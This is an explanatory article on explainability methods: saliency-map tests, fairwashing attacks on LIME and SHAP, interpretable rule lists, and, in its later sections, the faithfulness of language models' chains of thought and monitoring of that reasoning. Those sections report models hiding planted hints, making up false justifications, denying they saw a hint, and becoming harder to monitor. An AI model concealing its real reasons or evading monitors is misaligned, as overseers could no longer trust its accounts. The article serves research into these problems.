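*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result depends on the task. It describes networks trained on pictures that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in these pictures, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The method can therefore carry some information about a network, but this doesn't justify relying on it for ordinary photographs, where it failed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) offers a more useful way to distinguish between methods. In its image tests, every method that left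 the gradients unmodified responded to the scrambling.

Guided backpropagation would fail the same test on Inception v3 today, since neither has changed. How common the failure is among newer methods is harder to say. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that maps from HiT, an image network designed to be easier to interpret, change a great deal when its weights are randomised. But this is one network, tested by its own designers. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

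### Deleting the important pixels

Another common test replaces the map's highest-scoring pixels with a flat colour and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. If the network relies on those pixels, its accuracy should fall sharply.

A network's accuracy can collapse even when the deleted pixels are chosen at random. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that randomly deleting 90% of the pixels from photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million pictures, cut a network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. The network had not been trained on pictures with most of their pixels missing, so nobody could tell how much of the fall came from lost information and how much from the unfamiliar kind of picture.

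Deleting pixels from a picture can lower a network's accuracy because useful information is lost or because the network wasn't trained on pictures altered in this way. To separate these causes, researchers deleted the same share of pixels from every training and test picture, then trained new networks from scratch. With 90% of the pixels deleted at random, the new networks still reached 63.53% accuracy, so most of the original drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliarity of the altered pictures.

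A small artificial dataset shows how badly the simpler test can go wrong. Only 4 of its 16 input variables carried any information, and Hooker and colleagues ranked all 16 in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When variables were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't drop until all 12 useless variables were gone.

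They then used retraining to test the standard maps on three collections of photographs. Deleting the pixels that a good map ranks highest should lower accuracy more than deleting pixels at random. On ImageNet, accuracy was 63.53% after 90% of the pixels were deleted at random. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all lowered accuracy less than random deletion did, whatever share of the pixels was deleted. They also did no better than an edge detector. Two methods that combine maps from 15 noisy copies of each picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random deletion. These two tended to remove whole objects, while the other maps removed scattered pixels, which a network can probably infer from their neighbours.

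Other papers found similar weaknesses on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) removed pixels selected using integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or a version of SHAP, and accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were gone. GradCAM did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that GradCAM did well, and noted that integrated gradients did poorly despite satisfying its axioms.

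However, retraining produces a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose a hospital's network relies entirely on a tag in the corner of each X-ray, and a map correctly highlights the tag. If we delete the tag and retrain, the new network may learn to use the bones instead and do just as well. The map would then fail the test even though it was correct. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that duplicated information can hide a drop in accuracy, which is why they tested several levels of deletion. Their results are strong evidence that the common maps miss the pixels that matter most for the task, but weaker evidence about what the original network used.

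### Planting a false clue

A network that has learned to read X-ray tags will fail at a hospital that doesn't use them. Researchers call a clue like the tag a spurious signal, and finding one is perhaps the most practical way an explanation could help an engineer. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately built faulty networks to test whether explanations would expose them.

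In one experiment, networks sorted X-rays of hands by bone age. The researchers planted a clue, the hospital tag "MGH", in all the training pictures of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as faulty only if adding the tag to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into that group, and as normal only if no planted clue moved more than 10%. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and dog photographs, and with stripes and a blurred background as clues.

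The correct map for a faulty network highlights the tag and nothing else. The table gives the similarity of each method's maps to that ideal, where values from 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity and values above 0.75 high similarity:

| Method | Hands: network uses the tag | Hands: network ignores the tag | Dogs: network uses the tag | Dogs: network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
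| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods found the tag when it was in the picture and the network used it, but they also highlighted it when the network ignored it. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps pointed to the tag slightly more when the network ignored it than when the network used it. Guided backpropagation scored best at finding the tag and mostly worst on false alarms, as one would expect from a method that mainly traces edges, since a printed tag has many edges.

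An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one. For hand X-rays with no tag, the maps of the faulty and normal networks had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the methods, and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. The lower figures mean that the maps differed. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with the faulty one, and nothing in the maps points to a tag that isn't in the picture. With the blurred background, no method reliably exposed the fault, even in pictures that had the blur.

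Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that measures how strongly a network responds to a concept the user names. It detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, though not the blur. An engineer must already have thought of tags to test for them this way. In a trial with 200 people, those who weren't told about possible clues didn't conclusively reject the faulty networks with any of the methods.

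This is a poor result for the promise that explanations help people find errors, but it covers only images and only some methods. In the newsgroup example, LIME listed the word "Posting" among the reasons for a prediction, so a reader could notice a problem without already suspecting one. This is harder with a heat map, which highlights parts of an image without naming the feature that mattered. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes how general the failure is. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task and concludes that some may be effective against unknown clues.

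### How often the methods disagree

An engineer might have some reason to believe several methods if they described the same decision in the same way. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 said the results often disagreed. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

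Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One held the records of 4,937 defendants, with seven input variables each. For a network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders. The methods appeared to agree more when the researchers counted how many of each pair's top five variables matched, but even two random choices of five variables out of seven match on 71% of them on average, and always on at least 60%.

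The methods disagreed more on German credit records, which have 20 input variables, and more still on news articles. For the articles, the researchers compared the 11 highest-ranked words, about a quarter of an average text. Most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time, compared with about 2% for random rankings.

For photographs, LIME and SHAP, which both scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

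Some of the methods measure different things, so these figures are not error rates. Suppose a scorecard subtracts 4 points for each missed payment, and an applicant has none. The gradient ranks missed payments near the top, because one more would lower her score by 4 points. Multiplying the gradient by her number of missed payments gives zero, because missed payments did not lower her score. Both results correctly describe the scorecard, which is simple enough for anyone to read. In the experiments, these two methods disagreed strongly on every model trained on the defendants' records, including the simple ones.

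But people use both as lists of what mattered most. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. SHAP was the most popular choice.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This could help a bank avoid giving customers conflicting reasons for a decision, and if the training makes the model simpler, the explanations might improve too. But two methods can agree and both be wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show that the explanations are faithful to the model.

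### Explanations from a dishonest provider

In the experiments so far, everyone wanted the explanation to be right. A bank that discriminates against women would want an explanation that hides this, and it would control both the model and the choice of explanation. Using a misleading explanation to make an unfair model look fair is called fairwashing.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models that decided real cases on a single sensitive variable, either race or gender, and disguised them. LIME and SHAP judge a model partly by its output on altered cases that don't resemble real people, which is also the flaw in the simpler deletion test. A model that behaves differently on such cases can mislead them. The table gives the share of new cases in which the disguise moved the sensitive variable out of first place:

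| Data | What the model really used | LIME misled | SHAP misled | Decisions unchanged by the disguise against SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defendants | race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| US communities and crime | racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loan applicants | gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME had correctly given race a score of −0.42 and everything else zero. After the model was disguised, LIME gave race zero and a meaningless made-up variable 0.42. The disguise against LIME changed none of the model's decisions on the test cases, but the one against SHAP changed some, as the last column shows. In a harder version of the experiment, the SHAP disguise worked in only about 70% of cases.

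In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) similarly manipulated explanations produced by gradients, integrated gradients and a related method. They made image networks whose explanation maps showed the number 42 for every photograph. The maps had a similarity of about 0.8 to the intended pattern, and the networks' accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. In a simplified loan example, the explanation for a model that relied overwhelmingly on gender made it seem that only financial variables mattered.

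Anders and colleagues also proved that this is possible in general, and the reason is fairly simple. A photograph may have D = 3,000 pixel values, but real photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, perhaps d = 30. Training determines how the network responds to those 30 kinds of variation and leaves its response to the rest open, but a gradient map depends on all of them. For plain gradients, after suitable scaling, there is always a network with the same outputs on real data whose map matches any chosen target to within

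average squared error ≤ d / D

which here is 0.01. The proof assumes that real data have this structure, which researchers widely expect to hold for images.

A dishonest bank could also leave its network unchanged and publish a simple substitute for it. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) wrote a program that searches for short lists of rules that reproduce most of a model's decisions but look fairer. On US census records and Florida criminal records, it found rule lists that closely matched the original models but were considerably less unfair.

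Suppose a bank has equal numbers of male and female applicants and approves 70% of the men but only 50% of the women. A substitute that approves 70% of both could agree with the bank on every man and 80% of the women, or 90% of all applicants. The bank could truthfully advertise 90% agreement, even though the other 10% would all be women it had refused and the substitute would approve. If the bank only has to explain one woman's refusal, it can pick rules that refuse her too, so agreement in her case will be perfect.

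Testing the substitute on new applicants may not reveal that it is misleading. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), a follow-up to this work, found that such explanations can also match the model's decisions about people who weren't used to build them, and can carry over to other models.

With counterfactual explanations, a bank may be able to hide discrimination without building anything to do so. Goethals and colleagues imagine a bank that favours one demographic group. It could truthfully tell a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she had belonged to that group, or that she would have got it with twice her income. Both statements may be true of the model, so checking the one she received would find nothing wrong. If she were told about her income, she would probably try to earn more, without knowing that she had grounds for a complaint.

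### Defences and direct audits

Some of these tricks have partial remedies. Anders and colleagues restricted their maps to the ways in which real data vary, which removed most of the manipulation. The restricted maps also held up better against a network trained to produce misleading maps. However, the method requires an estimate of how real data vary, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Larger photographs would need more computing time. For LIME and SHAP, *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack by Slack and colleagues, so that attack was still a problem six years later.

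An auditor with access to the model and to real applications can more simply look at the decisions. The models that Slack and colleagues disguised to fool LIME still decided every real case on race or gender alone, and a table of outcomes by group would have shown this. The same kind of table would show that the bank approves 70% of men and 50% of women, however fair its published rules look. To check the cherry-picked counterfactual, the auditor could run the woman's application through the model again with only her demographic group changed.

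This last check would miss a model that uses a stand-in for the group, such as a postcode. A gap in approval rates also doesn't by itself show what caused it, and the auditor has to be sure that the model being tested is the one the bank uses. But none of these checks relies on the bank's own explanation. The refused applicant can't run them herself, because she has neither the model nor anyone else's application.

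## Experiments on language models that explain themselves

The explanations described so far came from a separate procedure run on the model, but a language model can also write its own. Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. A reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through problems in writing, produces a chain of thought before its answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) points out that these steps sound like a tutor helping a student.

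### How a model comes to write its reasons

A language model writes roughly one word at a time and calculates each word from all the text before it. If someone asks why it gave an answer, it writes the reply in the same way. It can draw on some of the internal activity behind its earlier answer, but its training mostly rewarded text that people would write or approve of, and nobody checked whether that text matched the activity.

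*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) cites an example from Anthropic, whose researchers used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation worked like a lookup table for "something near 36 plus something near 60". When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the textbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

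A chain of thought is more plausibly a record of the model's reasoning than an explanation written after the answer, because the model writes it first and then calculates the answer from it. But the answer also depends on the question and on everything the model calculates without writing it down. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter. The written steps never correct the mistake, so a reader who followed them would get a different answer from the model's.

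### Planting a hint

Researchers test these texts much as they tested saliency maps with X-ray tags, by planting an influence themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the standard design:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
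3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to D.
4. Check whether its chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted answer

Only the hint differs between the two runs, so it very probably caused the switch. An explanation that doesn't mention the hint omits the deciding factor.

In an early experiment of this kind, in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option always came in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers and never mentioned the order of the options.

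Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to reasoning models. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length and detail are not evidence of a complete account. Anthropic's researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they often made up false justifications instead.

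### Newer models, and what their users see

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Several of them came out in late 2025 or early 2026. With 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Another language model, acting as judge, decided that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Young also used a cruder test, which searched for words such as "professor", to compare the chain of thought with the final answer. The table gives the results for five of the models:

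| Model | Judge: reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint | Word search: hint appears in the reasoning | Word search: hint appears in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hints in most of its chains of thought but never in its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress this information in their answers. But the prompt asked them to select an option, not to justify it, and a model that only gave a short answer would also leave out the hints.

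The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. For DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic found 39% and Young 74.8%, while an experiment by Chua and Evans found 59%, according to Barez and colleagues. Young attributes the difference from Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When the hint was the professor's opinion, two methods of judging identical texts counted 97.3% and 53.9% of the chains as faithful. The first accepted any mention of the professor, while the second required the argument to depend on the professor's view.

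Neither 25% nor 75% is therefore a fixed property of a model. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that reasoning models were much more reliable than other language models at describing the cues that influenced them. In Young's results, the number of weights that a model uses for each word was almost unrelated to the rate. The kind of hint mattered more. The models acknowledged the hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a leaked answer key, but in only 35.5% when it was a false claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

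Researchers have found similar problems without planting hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that gave the same answer to two contradictory questions and justified each with a different argument. Reasoning models did better but were still not entirely faithful. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared chains of thought that led a model to opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. These were 96% as similar to each other as chains that led to the same answer. A similarity score can miss important differences, since one "not" can reverse an argument, but it did detect a noticeable change in GPT-4o's reasoning when its answer changed.

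### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought alone isn't enough to explain what a model did. They require its steps to be sound, the answer to depend on them, and the text to include every factor that mattered. They think the design of language models makes the last condition hard to meet. A network calculates many things in parallel and may reach one answer by several routes, while a written argument follows only one. To find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, carry out a calculation and match the question to similar ones from its training, but the text would probably give only one of these.

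They also estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Of the 42 papers on medical AI, 16 did.

A model's written explanation is incomplete because the network processes information along parallel routes, but any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. The omission matters when it hides something that determined the model's answer, and the hint experiments are better evidence that this happens than the network's design is.

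*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that these experiments mistake incomplete explanations for wrong ones. On three small models, the hint test classed at least 80% of chains as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then replaced each failed chain with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the written steps had contributed to the answer. In many settings more than 20% of the failed chains passed this test, and in one setting 60% did. A hint can therefore influence the answer partly through the written steps, for instance by leading the model to write an argument for D, which then leads it to answer D.

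This is a sound objection to calling such text irrelevant, but it doesn't make the text a good explanation. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant might fill her file with remarks about her debts and then refuse her because of what the file says. The remarks contributed to the refusal, but someone reading the file wouldn't learn that he wrote them because he disliked her.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many chains for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, writing 16 chains raised this rate to nearly 90% for one model. They infer that many single chains are incomplete rather than false. However, if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of the 16 would mention it 89% of the time, and a user normally sees only one chain. When the hint was a hidden label or a pattern of black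 squares, extra chains barely raised the rate.

Some chains of thought contain false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites reasoning models that used a hint in the question to choose their answer but wrote that they had seen no hint.

### When the model needs to write things down

The case for trusting a chain of thought is strongest when a model can't solve the problem without one. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of steps in a row before it produces the next word. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. If those results are wrong, the answer will usually be wrong too.

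In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into models' chains of thought and checked whether the answers changed. On some tasks the models relied heavily on the written reasoning, and on others they mostly ignored it. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, perhaps because they could solve more of the problems without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform well. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), answers depend more on the written steps when a problem requires heavier computation or when the model was trained to reason.

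This argument gives the loan applicant little reassurance, because a large language model could probably decide an application with 20 entries without writing anything. Her explanation might be what *Legibility is Not Interpretability* calls "performative", where the model goes on writing long after it has settled on an answer. Even when the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, they can leave out an influence. It might need a page of arithmetic to work out what she can afford, and still lower its estimate because of her postcode without writing that down.

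### Can a model report its own internal states?

A model could describe its reasons accurately if some part of it tracked what the rest was doing. To test for this, researchers identify the pattern of activity that represents a concept, such as "bread", and add it to one layer of the network instead of mentioning the concept in the question. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought.

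The results mean little without a false-alarm rate, which is how often the model reports an injected thought when nobody has injected one. If it answers yes in 30% of trials with an injection and 30% of trials without, its answers give no information about whether a thought was injected.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found a false-alarm rate of essentially zero in the Claude models that Anthropic sells. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, had fairly high rates, and none of them identified injected thoughts more often than it raised false alarms. The later training therefore seems to matter a great deal for the ability to detect injected thoughts.

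A model can have a low false-alarm rate and still miss many injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, and for 258 of them the model detected fewer than 32% of injections. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) reports similar variation in the smaller Gemma-3-12B, which located injected concepts correctly about 84% of the time for one set of concepts and 18% for another.

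These experiments suggest that models have patchy access to their own activity. They also test a much easier task than explaining a decision. A model that detects artificially added activity representing "bread" may still be unable to identify which of an applicant's 20 entries led to her application being refused.

### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

AI companies also use chains of thought to supervise their models. Another model reads the text and looks for signs of trouble, such as a plan to get around a safety rule. The text doesn't have to be complete, since one revealing sentence may be enough. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that this monitoring can work far better than watching only a model's actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, calls the approach promising but imperfect and warns that it may be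 fragile.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor in this way than the company's previous model. OpenAI has since reported a further decline in some tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models reason without writing steps and how much they can control what they write. Improvements in the initial training on text helped models reason without written steps, while some kinds of later training could give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. If it is right, the argument from necessity will apply to fewer problems over time, because better models can solve problems without the written steps that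 earlier models needed.

Reading more of the reasoning can make supervision worse. Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule-breaking by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't explain the increase or give the number of records. The institute warns that related models may have similar blind spots. But in other researchers' tests, seeing the reasoning helped.

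When a model's chain of thought becomes less useful for monitoring, extra training may partly reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's output. It improved monitoring in three models where this decline had occurred. But text that helps someone predict an output can still leave out what caused it.

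### What a user can infer

Users first need to know what the text on the screen is, because some companies display a summary of the chain of thought instead of the chain itself. Some models don't disclose their reasoning. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), GPT-5 gave the answer but declined to share its reasoning on 99 of 100 test items designed to draw it out, while Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other models never declined. The test's definition of declining was based on GPT-5's own responses, which partly explains the high figure.

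When the refused applicant asks the bank's chatbot for a reason, the chatbot may be explaining a decision that a separate credit network made. It could then only rephrase what the bank had given it, such as a list of SHAP scores. However fluent, its reply would be no more faithful to the network's computation than that list.

If a language model did make the decision, she can treat its explanation as an argument and check the parts that don't depend on the model's inner workings. She knows whether it overstates her debts, and she can redo the arithmetic. If it mentions her postcode, she has a good reason to ask the bank to investigate, but the postcode could have made a difference even if it isn't mentioned. The bank could find out by rerunning her application with only the postcode changed, preferably several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

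## Accuracy against explainability: what the comparisons show

A bank that used a scorecard would need none of these tests, because it could read the reason for a refusal off the applicant's points. The usual argument for a black box is that it makes fewer mistakes. Put precisely, the claim is that the best model a person can follow is less accurate than the best model of any kind:

cost = accuracy of the best model of any kind − accuracy of the best model a person can follow

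The best possible model of any kind is at least as accurate as the best possible model that people can follow, because the first group includes the second. The gap in accuracy can be zero, and the debate is about how often it is close to zero. Nobody knows the best possible model of either kind, so researchers compare the best ones they have found, and in those comparisons the model that people can follow is sometimes more accurate.

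The answer also depends on what counts as a model a person can follow. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. People call decision trees interpretable, but nobody could keep track of one with 200 questions.

### A chart without data

The best-known illustration of the claim that more accurate methods are less explainable is a chart in DARPA's slides of 11 August 2016 for organisations thinking of joining its programme. It plots accuracy against explainability, with deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, decision trees as the reverse, and a dozen or so other techniques in between.

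DARPA's chart has no numbers on either axis, and DARPA labelled it "notional". Gunning and Aha called their version a "notional graph" in 2019, and DARPA's Matt Turek was still showing the chart with that label in 2021. Rudin, who attributes the chart to the call for proposals, objects that it was not drawn from data and calls it "phony baloney" in slides published by the Philadelphia Fed.

She also doubts that anyone could produce such a chart fairly. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 would partly measure 34 years of progress. Removing parts from a complex model until it gets worse can also create an artificial trade-off, but nobody would build a simple model that way for a real problem.

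She also objects that the chart seems to assume a fixed dataset. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records of cables going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team made larger gains when it could see what a model was doing, notice errors in the data, fix them and retrain. The most accurate models they found were simple and used a few meaningful variables.

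This is one team's account of one project, but the mechanism is plausible. It also has a limit, because an engineer could use a readable model to clean the data and then train a black box on it.

DARPA never presented the chart as a measurement, so Rudin hasn't shown that it made a false claim. DARPA wrote in its call for proposals that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable, which a few counterexamples can't refute. But many people seem to have treated the chart as evidence, which it isn't, because it contains no data.

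### Three rules against COMPAS

The most famous counterexample involves COMPAS, a score with a secret formula that US courts use to predict new arrests. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, asked in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) whether a model short enough to print on a card could predict them as well.

They used records that ProPublica had collected on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. After they dropped incomplete records, 6,907 people remained, and 46% of them faced a new charge within two years. The researchers' program, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that makes this total as small as possible:

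share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The researchers choose λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to offset its penalty.

The search is difficult because there are so many possible lists. CORELS had about 122 conditions to choose from, such as "more than three prior offences", which gives 1.8 million lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. It avoids trying them all by working out when a list's first few rules already prevent it from beating the best list found so far. The first rule that fits a person decides that person's case, so later rules can't undo an earlier rule's mistake. Suppose the best complete list so far has a total of 0.36, and λ is 0.01. If two rules have already misclassified 35% of people, every list that starts with those rules will total at least 0.37, so CORELS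 can discard all those lists at once.

It usually finds the best list within seconds and proves within about ten minutes that no other list has a lower total. The proof covers only the training data and lists built from those conditions. For the Florida records, CORELS produced this model:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
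3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. For everyone else, predict no new charge.

Angelino and colleagues tested the approach by building rule lists from nine-tenths of the records and checking them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every record had been used for testing. The lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The difference, about 35 people out of 6,907, could be due to chance. Predicting "no new charge" for everybody would have been right 54% of the time, so neither method is impressive.

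Anyone can argue with the rules, because anyone can read them. A 19-year-old man with a clean record gets a prediction of "new charge", while a 19-year-old woman with the same record doesn't. A defendant can check that the court has his age right. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are only for prediction and aren't suitable for making policy, partly because they ignore the different costs of the two kinds of mistake. The list also gives a flat yes or no, but a related program that Rudin describes produces scorecards with probabilities. One of them predicts arrest within three years from five facts about age and prior arrests, with scores from −1 to 4:

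risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A score of −1 means a risk of 12%, a score of 1 means 50%, and a score of 4 means 95%.

### What the COMPAS comparison leaves out

This result is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it seems, because COMPAS isn't a complex machine-learning model. Rudin herself notes that experts designed it from surveys and that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore between a short public rule and a secret one. More relevantly, the same experiments found that the rule lists were as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and are far too complicated to follow.

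COMPAS's owner, equivant, has disputed comparisons of this kind. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* replied to a different article, published in January 2018, which had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. According to equivant, most of these concern a person's needs and don't affect the risk score. Rudin also writes that the score requires more than 130 factors, and one of her arguments depends on that number. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error. But if only ten entries affected the score, errors would affect fewer than 10% of scores. Outsiders can't check how many entries affect the score because the formula is secret.

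The secrecy also makes individual scores hard to check. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) lists people whom COMPAS rated a low risk for violence despite significant criminal histories. There may be good reasons for those scores, or somebody may have typed in the wrong number.

equivant's other complaint was that the article had no independent sample for validation. This applies to the CORELS result too. Angelino and colleagues tested each list on people it hadn't seen, but those people came from the same county and the same two years as the training data. COMPAS was not built from those records, so the rule list had a home advantage. It might do worse in Ohio, and the only way to know is to try it there.

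*It's COMPASlicated*, by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, argues more broadly that researchers often use this dataset to show off an algorithm without considering the complexities of criminal justice. For example, the records show who faced a new charge rather than who committed a new crime. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a model can score well partly by predicting where police patrol.

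### The FICO lending contest

In 2018 FICO, the US credit-scoring company, held a contest on a problem much closer to the bank's. It gave entrants data on about 10,000 loan applicants, including how long they had used credit and how many of their payments had been seriously late. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it.

Rudin's team ignored the first half of this and entered a model that needed no separate explanation. According to her, interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on these data, and her team's entry won one of the prizes. The organisers hadn't asked for an interpretable model because they hadn't expected anyone to build a good one.

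The winning entry was an additive model, which works out a separate contribution for each input variable and adds them up:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + …

Each f can be a curve, whereas a scorecard gives each item a fixed number of points. A rise in income might therefore matter a lot below £30,000 and hardly at all above £80,000. But a purely additive model can't represent an interaction between income and debt.

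The four-applicant bank from the section on explanation methods shows why this may not matter much. Its model gave an extra 0.3 to people who had both a high income and low debt. The best additive substitute misses this, so all its scores are slightly wrong:

| Applicant | Original score | Additive score | Decision (pass mark 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.2 | 0.125 | both refuse |
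| Low income, low debt | 0.3 | 0.375 | both refuse |
| High income, high debt | 0.5 | 0.575 | both refuse |
| High income, low debt | 0.9 | 0.825 | both approve |

The two models still make the same decision about every applicant. Accuracy measures only decisions, so a model can miss a real pattern in the data without becoming less accurate. With a pass mark of 0.55, the two models would make different decisions about the third applicant.

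The contest is decent evidence, but the account comes from Rudin, whose own team won a prize in it. Also, one of the input variables, "External Risk Estimate", appears to be a risk score that somebody else had calculated. If so, part of the complexity may have been hidden inside that input, and an applicant who learned that her external risk estimate was too low would still want to know why.

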